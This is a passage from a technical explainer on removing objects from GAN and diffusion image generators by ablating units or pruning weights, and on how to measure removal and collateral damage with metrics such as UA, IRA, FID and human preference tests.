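| 80 | 30% | 22% | 0.4 |

A researcher who wants to remove at least five points of trees for each point of damage added would stop at 20 units, while one who would settle for one point of trees would go on to 40. Going from 40 to 80 would be hard to justify, since it removes five points of trees and adds 13 points of damage. As with the rankings, the researcher should choose the number of units on one set of pictures and report the result on another.

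A program can also choose the number. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) did this to make a language model produce less toxic text. Their method learns which connections between components to cut, and a penalty on each cut discourages unnecessary ones. The researcher still has to choose the size of the penalty, which involves much the same judgment as choosing the number of cuts.

García-Carrasco and colleagues used a threshold instead, deleting each component whose removal changed the model's output by less than a fixed amount. At the same threshold, mean ablation generally let them delete more components than zero ablation. The number of units chosen with one replacement value may therefore be wrong for another.

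Any single number of units is arbitrary, so reporting results for several is often more informative. Li and Subramani used five settings, selecting between 1% and 30% of the components for each input. For an image generator, reporting the whole removal curve serves the same purpose.

### Full removal or partial scaling

A researcher can multiply a unit's activation by a number between 0 and 1 instead of zeroing it. This number can be one minus the unit's intervention coefficient, so a unit with a coefficient of 0.6 keeps 40% of its activation. The optimisation script on Hugging Face can test the top 20 units by zeroing them or by reducing each according to its coefficient.

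Partial scaling is useful when the top units also help to draw something else. Halving the activations of 40 units might remove as many trees as zeroing 20, with less damage to the buildings. This is easy to test by plotting the tree removal from each method against the same measure of collateral damage.

Halving a unit's activation may not remove half the trees. Suppose a later layer produces a tree wherever the unit's value exceeds 2, and the value at trees is usually 6. Halving it to 3 has no effect, but quartering it to 1.5 removes the tree. A researcher should therefore try several levels of reduction before concluding that a set of units has no effect.

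Pixelwise normalisation also weakens the effect of partly scaling units down in a Progressive GAN. If 20 units are three times the typical size and we halve them, the next layer's normalisation enlarges all the values at that position by about 17%, so the 20 units end up at 58% of their original strength instead of 50%. Zeroed units stay at zero because normalisation only rescales them.

Full ablation is also better for testing whether the generator depends on the units. A unit at half strength still has its highest values where the trees should go, so later layers can still use that information. Trees that remain after full ablation must come from something else. Some studies of sparse autoencoder features multiply activations by a negative number, which may push the picture away from the concept instead of just withholding it.

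## Measuring what was removed and what else changed

Judging a removal requires measuring both how much of the concept is gone and how much everything else has changed, because an edit can score perfectly on one measure while failing completely on the other.

### The share of pixels removed

For a generator without text prompts, the researcher draws many random inputs and runs each one twice, with the units intact and with the units ablated. A segmentation model marks the trees in both sets of pictures, and

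removal = 1 − (tree pixels after) / (tree pixels before).

If trees cover 20% of all pixels before the ablation and 9.3% after it, the ablation has removed 1 − 9.3/20, or about 53%, of the tree area. Bau and colleagues measured roughly this reduction in the church generator. As with the normalised ACE, dividing by the original area makes common and rare objects comparable.

Using the same inputs before and after ablation makes the measurement much more precise. Suppose tree cover varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 20 points. If we compare 1,000 ablated pictures with 1,000 unrelated, unablated ones, the standard error of the drop in tree cover is 0.9 points. If we instead compare 1,000 pictures before and after ablation, and the change per picture has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 0.3 points.

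The formula adds up the pixels of all pictures before dividing, so pictures with many trees count most. If one picture goes from 40% trees to 30% and another from 2% to none, the pooled removal is 29%, but averaging the removals for each picture gives 63%. Either figure is defensible if the researcher says which one it is.

A removal of 53% could also mean that about half the trees vanish or that every tree shrinks by about half. The share of pictures with no tree left shows which happened.

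### Unlearning accuracy and retain accuracy

A researcher can test a text-to-image model by prompting it for the erased object by name and counting how often the object still appears. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), for example, generates 100 images of the erased concept and runs a detector on them.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, built a benchmark that also measures what survives. They took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and converted every photograph into 60 painting styles. They then fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on the results, and trained classifiers to name the object and the style in a picture. When the target is an object, the benchmark has three accuracy scores:

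- Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images prompted with the target object that the classifier does not label as that object.
- In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of images prompted with other objects in which the classifier recognises the requested object.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the share of images in which the style classifier recognises the requested style.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, applies these scores to the ablation of sparse autoencoder features, which are learned components of a layer's activations. Baker generates 1,000 images, one for each of the 20 objects in each of 50 styles, using the same seed (starting noise) with and without the edit. If the target is trees, the 50 images prompted for trees determine the UA, and the other 950 determine the IRA and CRA.

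Retain scores can change which method looks best. Zhang and colleagues compared nine unlearning methods. On objects, UCE had the highest UA, 94%, but the lowest IRA, 39%, and the lowest CRA, 35%. SalUn had a UA of 87%, an IRA of 96% and a CRA of nearly 100%, so most people who wanted a model without dogs would prefer it to UCE.

A high UA is not always due to the edit, because the original model may already fail to draw the object. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, measured this for 79 everyday objects. Unedited Stable Diffusion left out the requested object in 5.7% of images when the prompt named it, and in 23.2% when the prompt was a long description that avoided the name. After erasure with a method called MACE, the figures were 98.6% and 70.5%. One way to correct for the starting point is

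(after − before) / (100% − before),

which gives 98.5% for names and 61.6% for descriptions. The correction assumes that images without the object before the edit would still lack it afterwards. Where the seeds match, a researcher can avoid the assumption by scoring only the images that did show the object before.

The retain score depends on which other objects are tested. Wei and colleagues tested random objects and objects similar to the target. Before any edit, the model drew about 94% of each group correctly. After erasure with the ESD method, it drew 88% of the random objects correctly but only 75% of the similar ones. For example, erasing bicycles made the model worse at drawing motorbikes. A test of tree removal should therefore include bushes, hedges and flowers as well as cars.

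The classifiers must also suit the generator that produces the images. Baker tested the released UnlearnCanvas classifiers on 100 images from a different generator, SDXL-Turbo. The style classifier was right on 6% of them, and the object classifier on 91%. After Baker retrained both on SDXL-Turbo's images, they reached 96% and 99%. With the released style classifier, even an edit that changed nothing would have had a CRA of about 6%, so it helps to score the unedited images first.

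Even a suitable classifier can only assign labels from a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues found that after ESD removed an object, the images often had no clear object at all, and the classifier labeled them "Sea" or "Trees" because they looked like waves or foliage. An image labeled "Sea" counts as a success if the target was dogs but as a failure if the target was the sea, which may be why ESD's UA for "Sea" was unusually low.

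Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, object to classifier scores more generally. They trained a model without any pictures in the style of Van Gogh, then prompted it for that style. This untaught model consistently drew another recognisable style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds. Two unlearning methods with UAs of 98% and 100% instead produced images whose style was inconsistent or barely present. Cho and colleagues propose comparing the likelihood that the edited and untaught models each assign to the other's images with the likelihood they assign to their own. By that measure, many methods moved the model further from the untaught one than it had been before unlearning.

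This objection is serious if the aim is a model that behaves as though it had never seen the concept, but weaker if the aim is to learn what the existing network does without certain units. Training a second generator on churches without trees would also take a lot of compute, and the new generator would probably use its units differently.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

The accuracy scores say little about how good the pictures look. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) makes this point about UnlearnCanvas, noting that its accuracies mainly indicate whether a concept is present. The usual automatic measure of quality is Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images:

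1. Run every image through the classifier Inception-v3 and record 2,048 numbers from one of its last layers.
2. For each set, compute the mean of these numbers and their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary together.
3. Compute the distance between the two sets.

With means μ and ν and covariance matrices *A* and *B*, the distance is

FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(*A*) + Tr(*B*) − 2 Tr((*A*^½ *B* *A*^½)^½),

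where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single number per image, this simplifies to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. An FID of 0 means that the two sets have the same means and covariances.

FID measures realism when images are compared with real photographs, and *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) reports that it rises steadily as artefacts are added to pictures of faces. Baker instead uses FID to compare edited images with the unedited ones, where it measures how much the edit changed the output, whether for better or worse.

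Even a perfect removal can raise the FID. Suppose one of the 2,048 numbers that FID uses to describe each picture is 1 for pictures with trees and 0 for others, and half of the comparison pictures have trees. The number's mean and standard deviation are then both 0.5. After a perfect removal both are 0, so this number alone adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the distance. To measure only collateral damage, the researcher should leave the target out of both sets, for example by using prompts for other objects or random inputs that produced no trees before the removal. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* measures preservation on other concepts and on 5,000 general captions, though with a different distance, CMMD.

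FID can also improve when an edit damages the model. In Wei and colleagues' object tests, ESD lowered the FID against real photographs from 42.9 to 34.8 but made the model worse at drawing similar objects. The photographs show everyday scenes, often with several objects, while the prompts ask for "an image of" one object. The FID may have fallen because the edited images looked more like everyday scenes.

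FID is also limited because it compares sets of pictures, not individual pictures. If an ablation turned every church into a different but equally realistic church, FID would hardly change. Comparing the area outside the tree region in each picture with the same area in the unedited version would reveal the change. Structural similarity (SSIM) is a common measure for such pairs. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) warns against relying on SSIM alone and adds ratings by people and by a multimodal language model.

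*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) points out that FID also combines quality and variety in one number, so a rise could mean that the generated churches look worse or that they are less varied. FID uses features that Inception-v3 learned from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and *FLD+* (2024) argues that this makes it less effective for images outside those classes.

Estimates of FID from small samples tend to be too high. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of images, so it is about 50 times as large with 1,000 images as with 50,000. They cite a constructed example in which FID estimates consistently rank two sets in the wrong order even with 50,000 images. Using the same number of images for every model doesn't solve the problem, because the bias differs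 between models, as Chong and Forsyth (2019) show in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*.

Chong and Forsyth address this by extrapolating the FID to an infinite sample. Chen and colleagues describe a simple version that computes the FID on two separate groups of images, one twice as large as the other, then doubles the larger group's FID and subtracts the smaller group's. If 10,000 images give an FID of 14 and another 20,000 give 12, the corrected FID is 2 × 12 − 14 = 10. Comparing edited and unedited images from the same inputs is somewhat safer, because an edit that changes nothing then has an FID of exactly 0 at any sample size. Even so, with 1,000 images, small differences in FID between two edits mean little.

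### Human preference

In a paired preference test, people see the original and the edited picture and choose the more realistic one. A score of 50% means that they have no preference. Bau and colleagues used such a test in 2018 for 20 units that seemed to cause visual artefacts. They collected 20,000 judgments, on 1,000 images for each of two ablations, and compared FIDs as well:

| | FID against real photographs | People who preferred the edited picture |
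|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artefact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The two measures agree, so the improvement is unlikely to be a quirk of Inception-v3. The FIDs come from 10,000 pictures that Bau and colleagues chose because the artefact units were highly active in them, so the gain on ordinary pictures is probably smaller.

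People notice distortions that a classifier might miss, but their answers depend on the question. If they are asked only which picture is more realistic, they also need to be asked whether the tree is gone and whether the church is still the same church. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) adds that human ratings are expensive, vary a lot between people, and fail to detect missing variety. For example, a generator that drew the same realistic church every time could win every comparison.

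### How a single number misleads

Baker points out that replacing every image with noise maximises UA, while leaving every image unchanged maximises IRA. Baker therefore also reports the mean of the two. Here are three imaginary attempts to remove trees, using Baker's 1,000 prompts:

| Edit | UA | IRA | CRA | Mean of UA and IRA | IRA for the worst object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace every image with noise | 100% | 5% | 2% | 53% | 0% |
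| Change nothing | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Remove the trees from 45 of 50 images, and all flowers | 90% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 0% |

The table assumes that the classifiers make no mistakes on real pictures and label all noise as "Sea" in a single style. Noise then counts as correct for the 50 sea prompts (5% of 950) and for the 19 non-tree prompts in that style (2%).

Both useless edits score poorly on the mean, although noise scores slightly higher than doing nothing. But an edit that has made the model unable to draw flowers scores 92%, because flowers account for only 50 of the 950 other images. If the same number of failures were spread evenly over the 19 other objects, the mean would be identical, but the worst object would still have an IRA of 94%. The average over all classes hid the damage in the same way in the ski resort experiment. Reporting the worst class next to the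 average solves this problem.

Averaging over targets can also hide failures. With automatically chosen strengths, Baker's method has a mean score of 0.83 over the 20 objects but scores exactly 0.50 for "Sea", the same as an edit that does nothing.

None of these scores measures what replaces the object. In some of the generators that Bau and colleagues tested in 2018, ablating window units replaced windows with similar objects such as paintings. The number of window pixels falls whether the generator draws a painting or a bare wall. Such a replacement is still evidence that the ablated units helped to draw windows, but it is a failure if the goal was an empty wall.

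To see what replaced the windows, the researcher can take all pixels that the segmentation model labelled "window" before the ablation and count their labels afterwards. If 15% are still window, 60% are wall and 25% are painting, the ablation removed 85% of the window pixels, but only 60% of the original window pixels became wall. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with whole images. Removed objects mostly turned into "Sea" or "Trees" with ESD, but into 11 different objects with SalUn.

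### Controls

Ablating the same number of random units shows how much of the effect is due to the choice of units. In the artefact experiment, ablating 20 random units changed neither the FID nor people's preferences, so the generator can evidently lose 20 units without its images getting worse.

A single random set could have unusually little effect, so it is better to draw many. If the choice of units were no better than random, the chosen units would have a 5% chance of removing more trees than every one of 19 random sets, and a 1% chance with 99 sets.

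Ablating the units for another concept is a stricter control than ablating random units, which may be inactive or have little influence on the picture. Suppose ablating the tree units removes 53% of the trees and 5% of the domes, while ablating the dome units removes 6% of the trees and 60% of the domes. Both sets influence the picture, and each mainly affects its own object. If the dome units also removed 40% of the trees, the tree result would be much weaker evidence of a specific link between the tree units and trees. Zhang and colleagues publish a full grid of such results for ESD, with a row for each target and a column for each concept tested.

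The final measurement needs held-out images, as in the classifier rankings. When Baker searched for the best strength by generating images, the search prompts were worded differently from the test prompts but covered the same 50 styles so, as Baker acknowledges, the resulting strengths were not tested on fully held-out data. The automatically chosen strengths don't have this problem, because choosing them involved no test prompts.

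Each prompt needs several seeds because the same prompt can produce a tree with one seed and none with another. Baker used one seed, so each object's UA depends on 50 images. If the true UA is 90%, chance can easily move the measured UA by 8 points in either direction. Five seeds per prompt would cut this to about 4 points if the images were independent, but images from the same prompt are usually somewhat alike. The mean UA over all 20 objects is much more reliable than the UA of any single object.

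### When the same model selects and scores

In both of their papers, Bau and colleagues used one segmentation model to find the tree units and to count the trees that disappeared, so the model's mistakes can affect both steps. Testing on held-out pictures doesn't solve this problem, because the model makes the same mistakes on new pictures.

Suppose the model labels 20% of all pixels as trees, but a quarter of these are really hedges. The ranking will then include units that draw hedges. If ablating the top 20 units removes every hedge and a third of the real trees, the pixels labeled as trees drop from 20% to 10%, so the measured removal is 50% when the true figure is 33%. A comparison with ablating random units would not expose the error, because that would leave both the hedges and the trees in place.

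This circularity is worse for intervention coefficients than for overlap rankings. With both, though, the score counts a tree as removed even if the ablation has only distorted it so much that the model no longer recognizes it.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. In the hedge example, a detector that can tell hedges from trees would report the correct 33%, and the gap between 50% and 33% would prompt someone to look at the pictures. Ideally the second detector has a different design and different training data, since two models trained on the same outlines may both label hedges as trees.

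Baker's experiment is partly protected in this way, because the segmentation model SAM 3 marks the objects for selecting features and a separately trained classifier scores the result. But when Baker searched for strengths by generating images, the released object classifier scored the images during the search, and a retrained classifier of the same design scored the final images. The two classifiers may share weaknesses, so those final scores could be somewhat too high.

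Where two detectors disagree, people can check a few hundred pairs of pictures to decide which is right. They should also check some pairs on which the detectors agree, because both may have missed the same distorted trees.

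## Which objects could be removed from GAN images

Bau and colleagues carried out the best-known removals on Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene. Zeroing 20 of a layer's 512 units nearly erased some objects but only shrank others.

### Church trees and the walls behind them

In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed 53.3% of the tree area from the church generator's pictures by zeroing the 20 units that overlapped most with trees. This left fewer and smaller trees. Bau and colleagues describe the pictures as about as realistic as before but give no score for realism.

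When trees were removed, walls and windows appeared in their place. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had computed more of the building than was needed for the finished picture, and that suppressing the trees revealed it. They take this as strong evidence that the network has learned a structured model of the scene and not just patterns of visible pixels.

The pictures also fit a more modest explanation, in which the generator represents no wall behind the tree until the ablation. Later layers combine neighbouring positions, so once the tree signal is gone, they could continue the wall from the parts of the church on either side of the tree. The generator is deterministic, so running the same random input again would produce the same wall under either explanation.

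Examining the 492 units that stay on could help show whether the generator stores the hidden wall or infers it from the surroundings. If these units store the wall, their values at the tree's position should predict details that the surroundings do not, such as whether a window will appear there. Copying those values to the position of a tree in front of another church should then make the window appear there too. Without such a test, the revealed walls show that the generator can complete a building plausibly, but not where the information comes from.

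Some later generators do store hidden objects. *BlobGAN* (Epstein, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a generator that first lays out a scene as elliptical "blobs", each with a position, a size and a list of features, stacked from back to front. A second network turns the layout into a picture. Training uses no object labels, yet individual blobs come to represent beds, windows or lamps. Moving a blob aside can uncover a curtain, dresser or nightstand behind it, because the hidden object has its own blob. *BlobGAN* shows that a GAN can learn about hidden objects from flat photographs, but Progressive GAN has no such stack of blobs. *Compositional Transformers for Scene Generation* (2021) describes another generator built from separate object components, in which removing an object also updates its shadows and reflections.

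### Conference rooms, and windows in five kinds of scene

In 2018, Bau and colleagues compared how well five kinds of object could be removed from the images of one conference-room generator. For each object, they zeroed 20 units, chosen by intervention coefficient, over the whole feature map. They then measured the share of the object's pixels that disappeared in 1,000 random images. This removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

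They then removed windows from generators for five kinds of scene, again ablating 20 units chosen separately for each generator. Windows were easier to remove from conference rooms than from the other scenes. In bedrooms, they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs had been in conference rooms. So how easily windows can be removed depends on the kind of scene.

Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of removing an object depends on how optional the generator has learned it to be. A conference room may or may not have people in it, but it nearly always has chairs. The researchers add that building codes require windows in bedrooms and that the generator seems to have picked up the pattern. But the generator learns from how often the photographs show a window, and many photographs of bedrooms with windows won't include them.

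This hypothesis has a plausible mechanism. If only some training pictures contain people, something in the fourth layer has to differ between pictures with and without them, and the later layers learn to draw a complete room in both cases. Chairs need no such signal if nearly every conference room has them. The later layers may then never have had to draw a conference room with the chair units off, so they would not have learned what to draw in place of the chairs.

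### Other reasons why chairs might stay

The number of units could explain much of the same pattern. If 60 units contributed equally to chairs and 20 to curtains, zeroing 20 units for each object would remove a third of the chairs and all of the curtains, even if both objects were equally optional. Unit counts do vary this much between objects, and the living-room generator has 65 units for sofas. In an older experiment, Radford, Metz and Chintala removed most of the windows from a bedroom generator, but they dropped 200 feature maps to do it. Their network had a different design, so this is only a hint that a larger ablation would remove bedroom windows in a Progressive GAN.

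Counts from StyleGAN2 suggest that the objects found in nearly every picture tend to have the most channels. Wu and colleagues assigned about 116 (27.6%) of the 421 localised channels in their bedroom generator to the bed. In their car generator, about 300 of the 913 localised channels belonged to car windows and about 250 to wheels. These regions are also large or detailed, which may be why they have so many channels. Many of the channels may change only colour or shape, so the counts don't show how many would have to be switched off to remove a bed.

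A poor ranking could also leave chairs in place. The search for coefficients has trouble when many units can substitute for one another, which may well be the case for an object that the generator must draw every time. If so, the 20 units Bau and colleagues used to remove chairs might be less well chosen than the 20 they used for curtains. Trying several rankings on the same generator would help test this, since a bad ranking is less likely to be the reason if the object remains under all of them.

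These explanations can all be true at once. A generator might spread chairs over many units because it always has to draw them, and this spreading makes the units harder to rank. Extending the removal curve for chairs well beyond 20 units could separate the effect of spreading from the lack of an alternative. If chairs vanished at 60 units and left a clean floor, the main obstacle was that too few units had been ablated. If the rest of the room became distorted before the chairs were gone, the generator probably had no good way to draw a conference room without them.

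*BlobGAN* provides the most direct evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, because its examples show that an object can be removed even when nearly all the training pictures contain it. Epstein and colleagues trained a model on pictures of bedrooms, almost all of which had beds, and could still produce bedrooms without beds by deleting one blob. They removed windows in the same way. In a model trained on kitchens, living rooms and dining rooms together, a single blob produced coffee tables, kitchen islands and dining tables, and deleting it removed them. They illustrate these removals with example pictures and don't give a removal rate.

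Two features of the design probably make this possible. The bedroom model has only ten blobs, so few of them can represent any one object. And wherever no blob covers a position, the generator receives a learned background vector, so deleting the bed leaves an input that is normal for wall or floor. Zeroing chair units in a Progressive GAN does not guarantee a normal input. Replacing their values with typical values from bare floor would be a fairer test of whether the chairs can be removed.

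Another experiment by Epstein and colleagues supports a weaker form of the hypothesis, that objects a scene must contain may encourage a network to spread its representation, even though a suitable design can prevent this. They deleted blobs at random during training, hoping to make the blobs more independent. Training got worse, and the model spread objects over more blobs, which made them harder to control. They attribute this to some scenes needing certain objects; a kitchen, for example, is unlikely to lack a refrigerator.

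The hypothesis is a reasonable explanation of the results so far, but Bau and colleagues' own evidence covers at most ten combinations, from five objects in one scene and one object in five scenes. A better test would count how many training photographs contain each object and compare this with the share removed, while accounting for the number of matching units.

### Why a door does not appear in the sky

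Experiments with adding doors show that later layers can strongly affect the result of an intervention. In 2018, Bau and colleagues found that the doors they added to church buildings took on a size, colour and orientation that suited the wall. Where there was already a door, the intervention sometimes only enlarged it. The same change to the fourth layer produced no door in the sky.

Later layers can therefore cancel a change when the rest of the activations don't fit it. They might also undo a change when units are removed. For example, a table, a screen and a carpet in a room might be enough for later layers to draw chairs even with the chair units off. The door experiment suggests this is possible but doesn't show that it happens.

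Herdt and Maass (2024), in *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations*, copied the activations of all the channels at one position in a picture and pasted them at another, instead of changing only a selected set of channels. They say this lets them paint a structure into any context. If so, the sky information in the 492 units that Bau and colleagues left unchanged may be part of what prevents a door from appearing in the sky. Their evidence is mainly example pictures, several of stained tissue, so it would be worth repeating Bau and colleagues' door counts with this method.

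Changing one object can also affect a distant one. According to *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), adding windows to the wall in kitchen images from a Progressive GAN makes reflections appear on shiny tabletops, and removing windows reduces them. Someone who wants a realistic kitchen without windows would want the reflections gone too, but a measurement of all changes outside the window area would count their loss as collateral damage.

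### Removing visual artefacts

A unit can also cause stains, smears or impossible textures. To find such units, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures out of 1,000 that most activated each of the 512 units in the fourth layer. In about ten minutes, they picked 20 units whose pictures had obvious defects. Zeroing these units improved FID from 43.16 to 27.14, and people preferred the resulting pictures, while zeroing 20 random units made no difference.

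This improvement is larger than one might expect from removing parts of a trained network. It fits the idea that optional content is easier to remove, since a generator can produce good images without stains.

Bau and colleagues also tried to automate the choice. They scored each unit by the FID of the pictures that activated it most and selected the 20 with the worst scores. Ten of these were among the 20 that people had picked, whereas two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one unit on average. Some of the mismatch arises because pictures can score badly for being unusual, even when they aren't defective. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found that the unit with the fifth-worst FID in a layer of another church generator produced natural-looking pictures.

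Tousi and colleagues instead trained a classifier on 2,000 pictures that they had labelled as normal or defective, along with some real photographs. They used Grad-CAM, a method that marks the image regions most responsible for a classifier's decision, to locate the defects, and ranked units by their overlap with these regions. They tested this on 1,000 defective pictures from each of three Progressive GANs. The FIDs were:

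| Pictures | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective, unchanged | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units overlapping the defects ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Overlapping units scaled down in several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal, unchanged | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

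Ranking units by their overlap with the defects worked better than ranking them by FID in all three generators. For faces, the units with the worst FID were a worse choice than random units. Bau and colleagues' automatic method therefore doesn't work reliably for every generator.

The method in the fifth row multiplies each selected unit's activation by 0.9 × (1 − its normalised defect score) in successive layers, up to the sixth. A unit with the highest score is set to zero, and one with a score of 0.5 keeps 45% of its activation. The method closed about 94% of the FID gap between defective and normal pictures for churches, 64% for bedrooms and 23% for faces.

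Random ablation raised the FID by about six points here but made no difference in 2018. The number of ablated units may explain the difference. Tousi and colleagues give their standard setting as 20% of a layer, or about 102 of 512 units, and they found that the FID rose steeply as they ablated more units. In one church picture, removing more units shrank a stain but also degraded the trees and the church.

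Which units are ablated can matter more than how many. In another image, ablating the top 20 units on either automatic list failed to remove a texture error, but ablating 15 units that Tousi and colleagues picked by hand removed it. Several units contributed to the error, and the automatic lists had missed some of them.

People also checked 500 corrected pictures from each generator. They judged between 86% and 96% of them improved, but only about half normal. Some corrections altered things that were not defects. A few faces lost their glasses, and the structure of one church changed.

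### How well the results carry over to later GANs

The closest repetition on a later generator concerns watermarks. Some of StyleGAN2's church pictures have text across the middle or bottom, learned from stock photographs. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* marks the text in ten pictures, finds the 60 units that correlate with it most, and zeroes them:

| Watermarks in 1,000 pictures | Middle | Bottom |
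|---|---|---|
| No change | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units zeroed | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units zeroed | 0 | 4 |
| Small edit to the weights | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing units can remove an object from StyleGAN2 pictures. Zeroing 30 units removed all of one kind of text but left about a quarter of the other. Zeroing 60 removed only two more watermarks and began to distort the churches. The weight edit was more precise, although it used a picture already cleaned by the 30-unit ablation as its example of successful removal.

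Results for artefacts are less encouraging. Tousi and colleagues lowered the FID of 100 defective StyleGAN2 faces from 117.91 to 113.08, and that of another generator, U-net GAN, from 145.15 to 143.85. With only 100 pictures, these gains are too small to mean much. They also had to score units separately for each picture because they struggled to find one fixed set of defective units for StyleGAN2.

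In *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, Jeong, Han and Choi (2021) chose units without using labels or a classifier. They looked for units whose activation drops quickly when the random input changes, because they expected defects to occupy small, isolated regions of the input space. They weakened these units in the 1,000 pictures they most suspected of having defects, then measured realism by comparing each picture's features with those of real photographs. The realism score rose for all four StyleGAN2 models, though only barely for horses. For faces, it rose from 1.069 to 1.097. For Progressive GANs, it rose slightly for faces but fell from 1.017 to 1.002 for bedrooms and from 1.012 to 1.000 for churches. They suggest that severe defects need a more sophisticated method than simple ablation. They don't report the effect of weakening random units, so it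 is unclear how much of the StyleGAN2 gain depends on which units they chose.

Most work on StyleGAN channels aims to adjust an attribute rather than remove an object. For 16 of 26 facial attributes, Wu and colleagues found at least one channel that controlled the attribute on its own. Gray hair had just one such channel, while hairstyles had several, each for a different style. *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023) finds channels for about 35 facial attributes by ranking gradients, using 20 to 50 example pictures for each. These results show that individual channels remain useful for editing images in newer generators. But turning hair gray is much easier than drawing a bedroom without a bed, because faces with and without gray hair both occur in the training data.

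StyleGAN2 also differs from Progressive GAN in how it receives its random input, and this affects any ablation. A Progressive GAN receives the input once, at the first layer, so all the information about a picture that reaches the later layers passes through the fourth. StyleGAN models start from a learned constant and feed a transformed version of the random input into every level of the network, as Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks*. The later layers therefore still receive information about the original picture after a researcher zeroes units in one layer. Herdt and Maass mention the same complication for painting, where the structure that a pasted activation produces also depends on these later inputs. An object that survives an ablation in StyleGAN2 might depend on other units in the same layer, or on what the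 later layers receive directly. None of these studies repeats the conference-room comparison on StyleGAN2, so it remains unknown whether tables and chairs would be as hard to remove there.

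## Removing objects from diffusion models by pruning neurons

A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion generates a picture in many passes through the same layers, whereas a Progressive GAN uses one pass. Developers add noise to captioned images and train the network to predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. To generate a picture, a program starts with pure noise and a prompt. At each step, often 50 in total, it uses the network to predict the noise and removes some of it. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

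When a diffusion model makes a picture in 50 steps, each unit acts 50 times, and a unit that is active while the outline of a dog forms in step 5 may be inactive in step 45. A researcher has to decide which steps to use for ranking the units and in which steps to turn them off. An object removed in an early step may return, because the prompt enters the network again at every later step.

The prompt also makes ranking easier, because it supplies a label for the concept. To find the neurons that draw golf balls, one can compare activations for the prompts "a golf ball in a garden" and "a garden", without a segmentation model. But the prompt labels the whole picture rather than the pixels of the ball, and the label can be wrong, because the model sometimes leaves out the requested object. A ranking based on prompts would still count those pictures as containing it.

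### How ConceptPrune selects weights

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, look for concepts in the 16 feed-forward blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5. At each image position, such a block takes a list of numbers, computes a longer list of hidden activations, and combines these into an output list of the original length. In the widest blocks, there are 5,120 hidden units and 1,280 outputs. The last stage is a matrix *W*, whose entry *Wᵢⱼ* is the weight with which hidden unit *j* contributes to output *i*. ConceptPrune changes only this matrix:

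1. Write pairs of prompts with and without the object, using about a dozen scenes such as a road, a beach and a forest.
2. Generate both pictures of a pair from the same starting noise and record the hidden activations.
3. Score every weight once for the prompts with the object and once for those without it.
4. Mark a weight as "skilled" if its score with the object is in the top 2% of its row and higher than its score without the object.
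5. Do this for each of the first ten of 50 steps, and collect every weight marked in at least one of them.
6. Set these weights to zero.

The score is

score*ᵢⱼ* = |*Wᵢⱼ*| × ‖*hⱼ*‖,

where ‖*hⱼ*‖ is the norm of the hidden unit's activations, the square root of the sum of their squares over all prompts and positions. It comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models that deletes the lowest-scoring weights. ConceptPrune deletes weights from the top of the ranking instead.

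Take a weight of 0.5 whose hidden unit has a norm of 8 with the object and 3 without it. Its scores are 0.5 × 8 = 4.0 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The table compares it with three other invented weights in the same row, where the top 2% starts at a score of 3.5:

| Weight | Norm with object | Norm without | Score with object | Score without | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 3 | 4.0 | 1.5 | removed |
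| 0.2 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | kept, score too low |
| 0.6 | 9 | 10 | 5.4 | 6.0 | kept, higher without the object |
| 0.6 | 9 | 8.9 | 5.4 | 5.3 | removed |

The last weight is worrying because its hidden unit is about equally active in both cases. ConceptPrune requires the score to be higher with the object than without it, but sets no minimum difference. Both scores contain the same |*Wᵢⱼ*|, so this comparison depends only on the hidden unit's activations. The weight's size matters only for reaching the top 2%.

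The norm also discards position. A hidden unit with a value of 4 at four positions has a norm of 8, and so does a unit with a value of 1 at 64 positions, so the score can't distinguish a strong response on the golf ball from a weak response across the lawn. An overlap score could.

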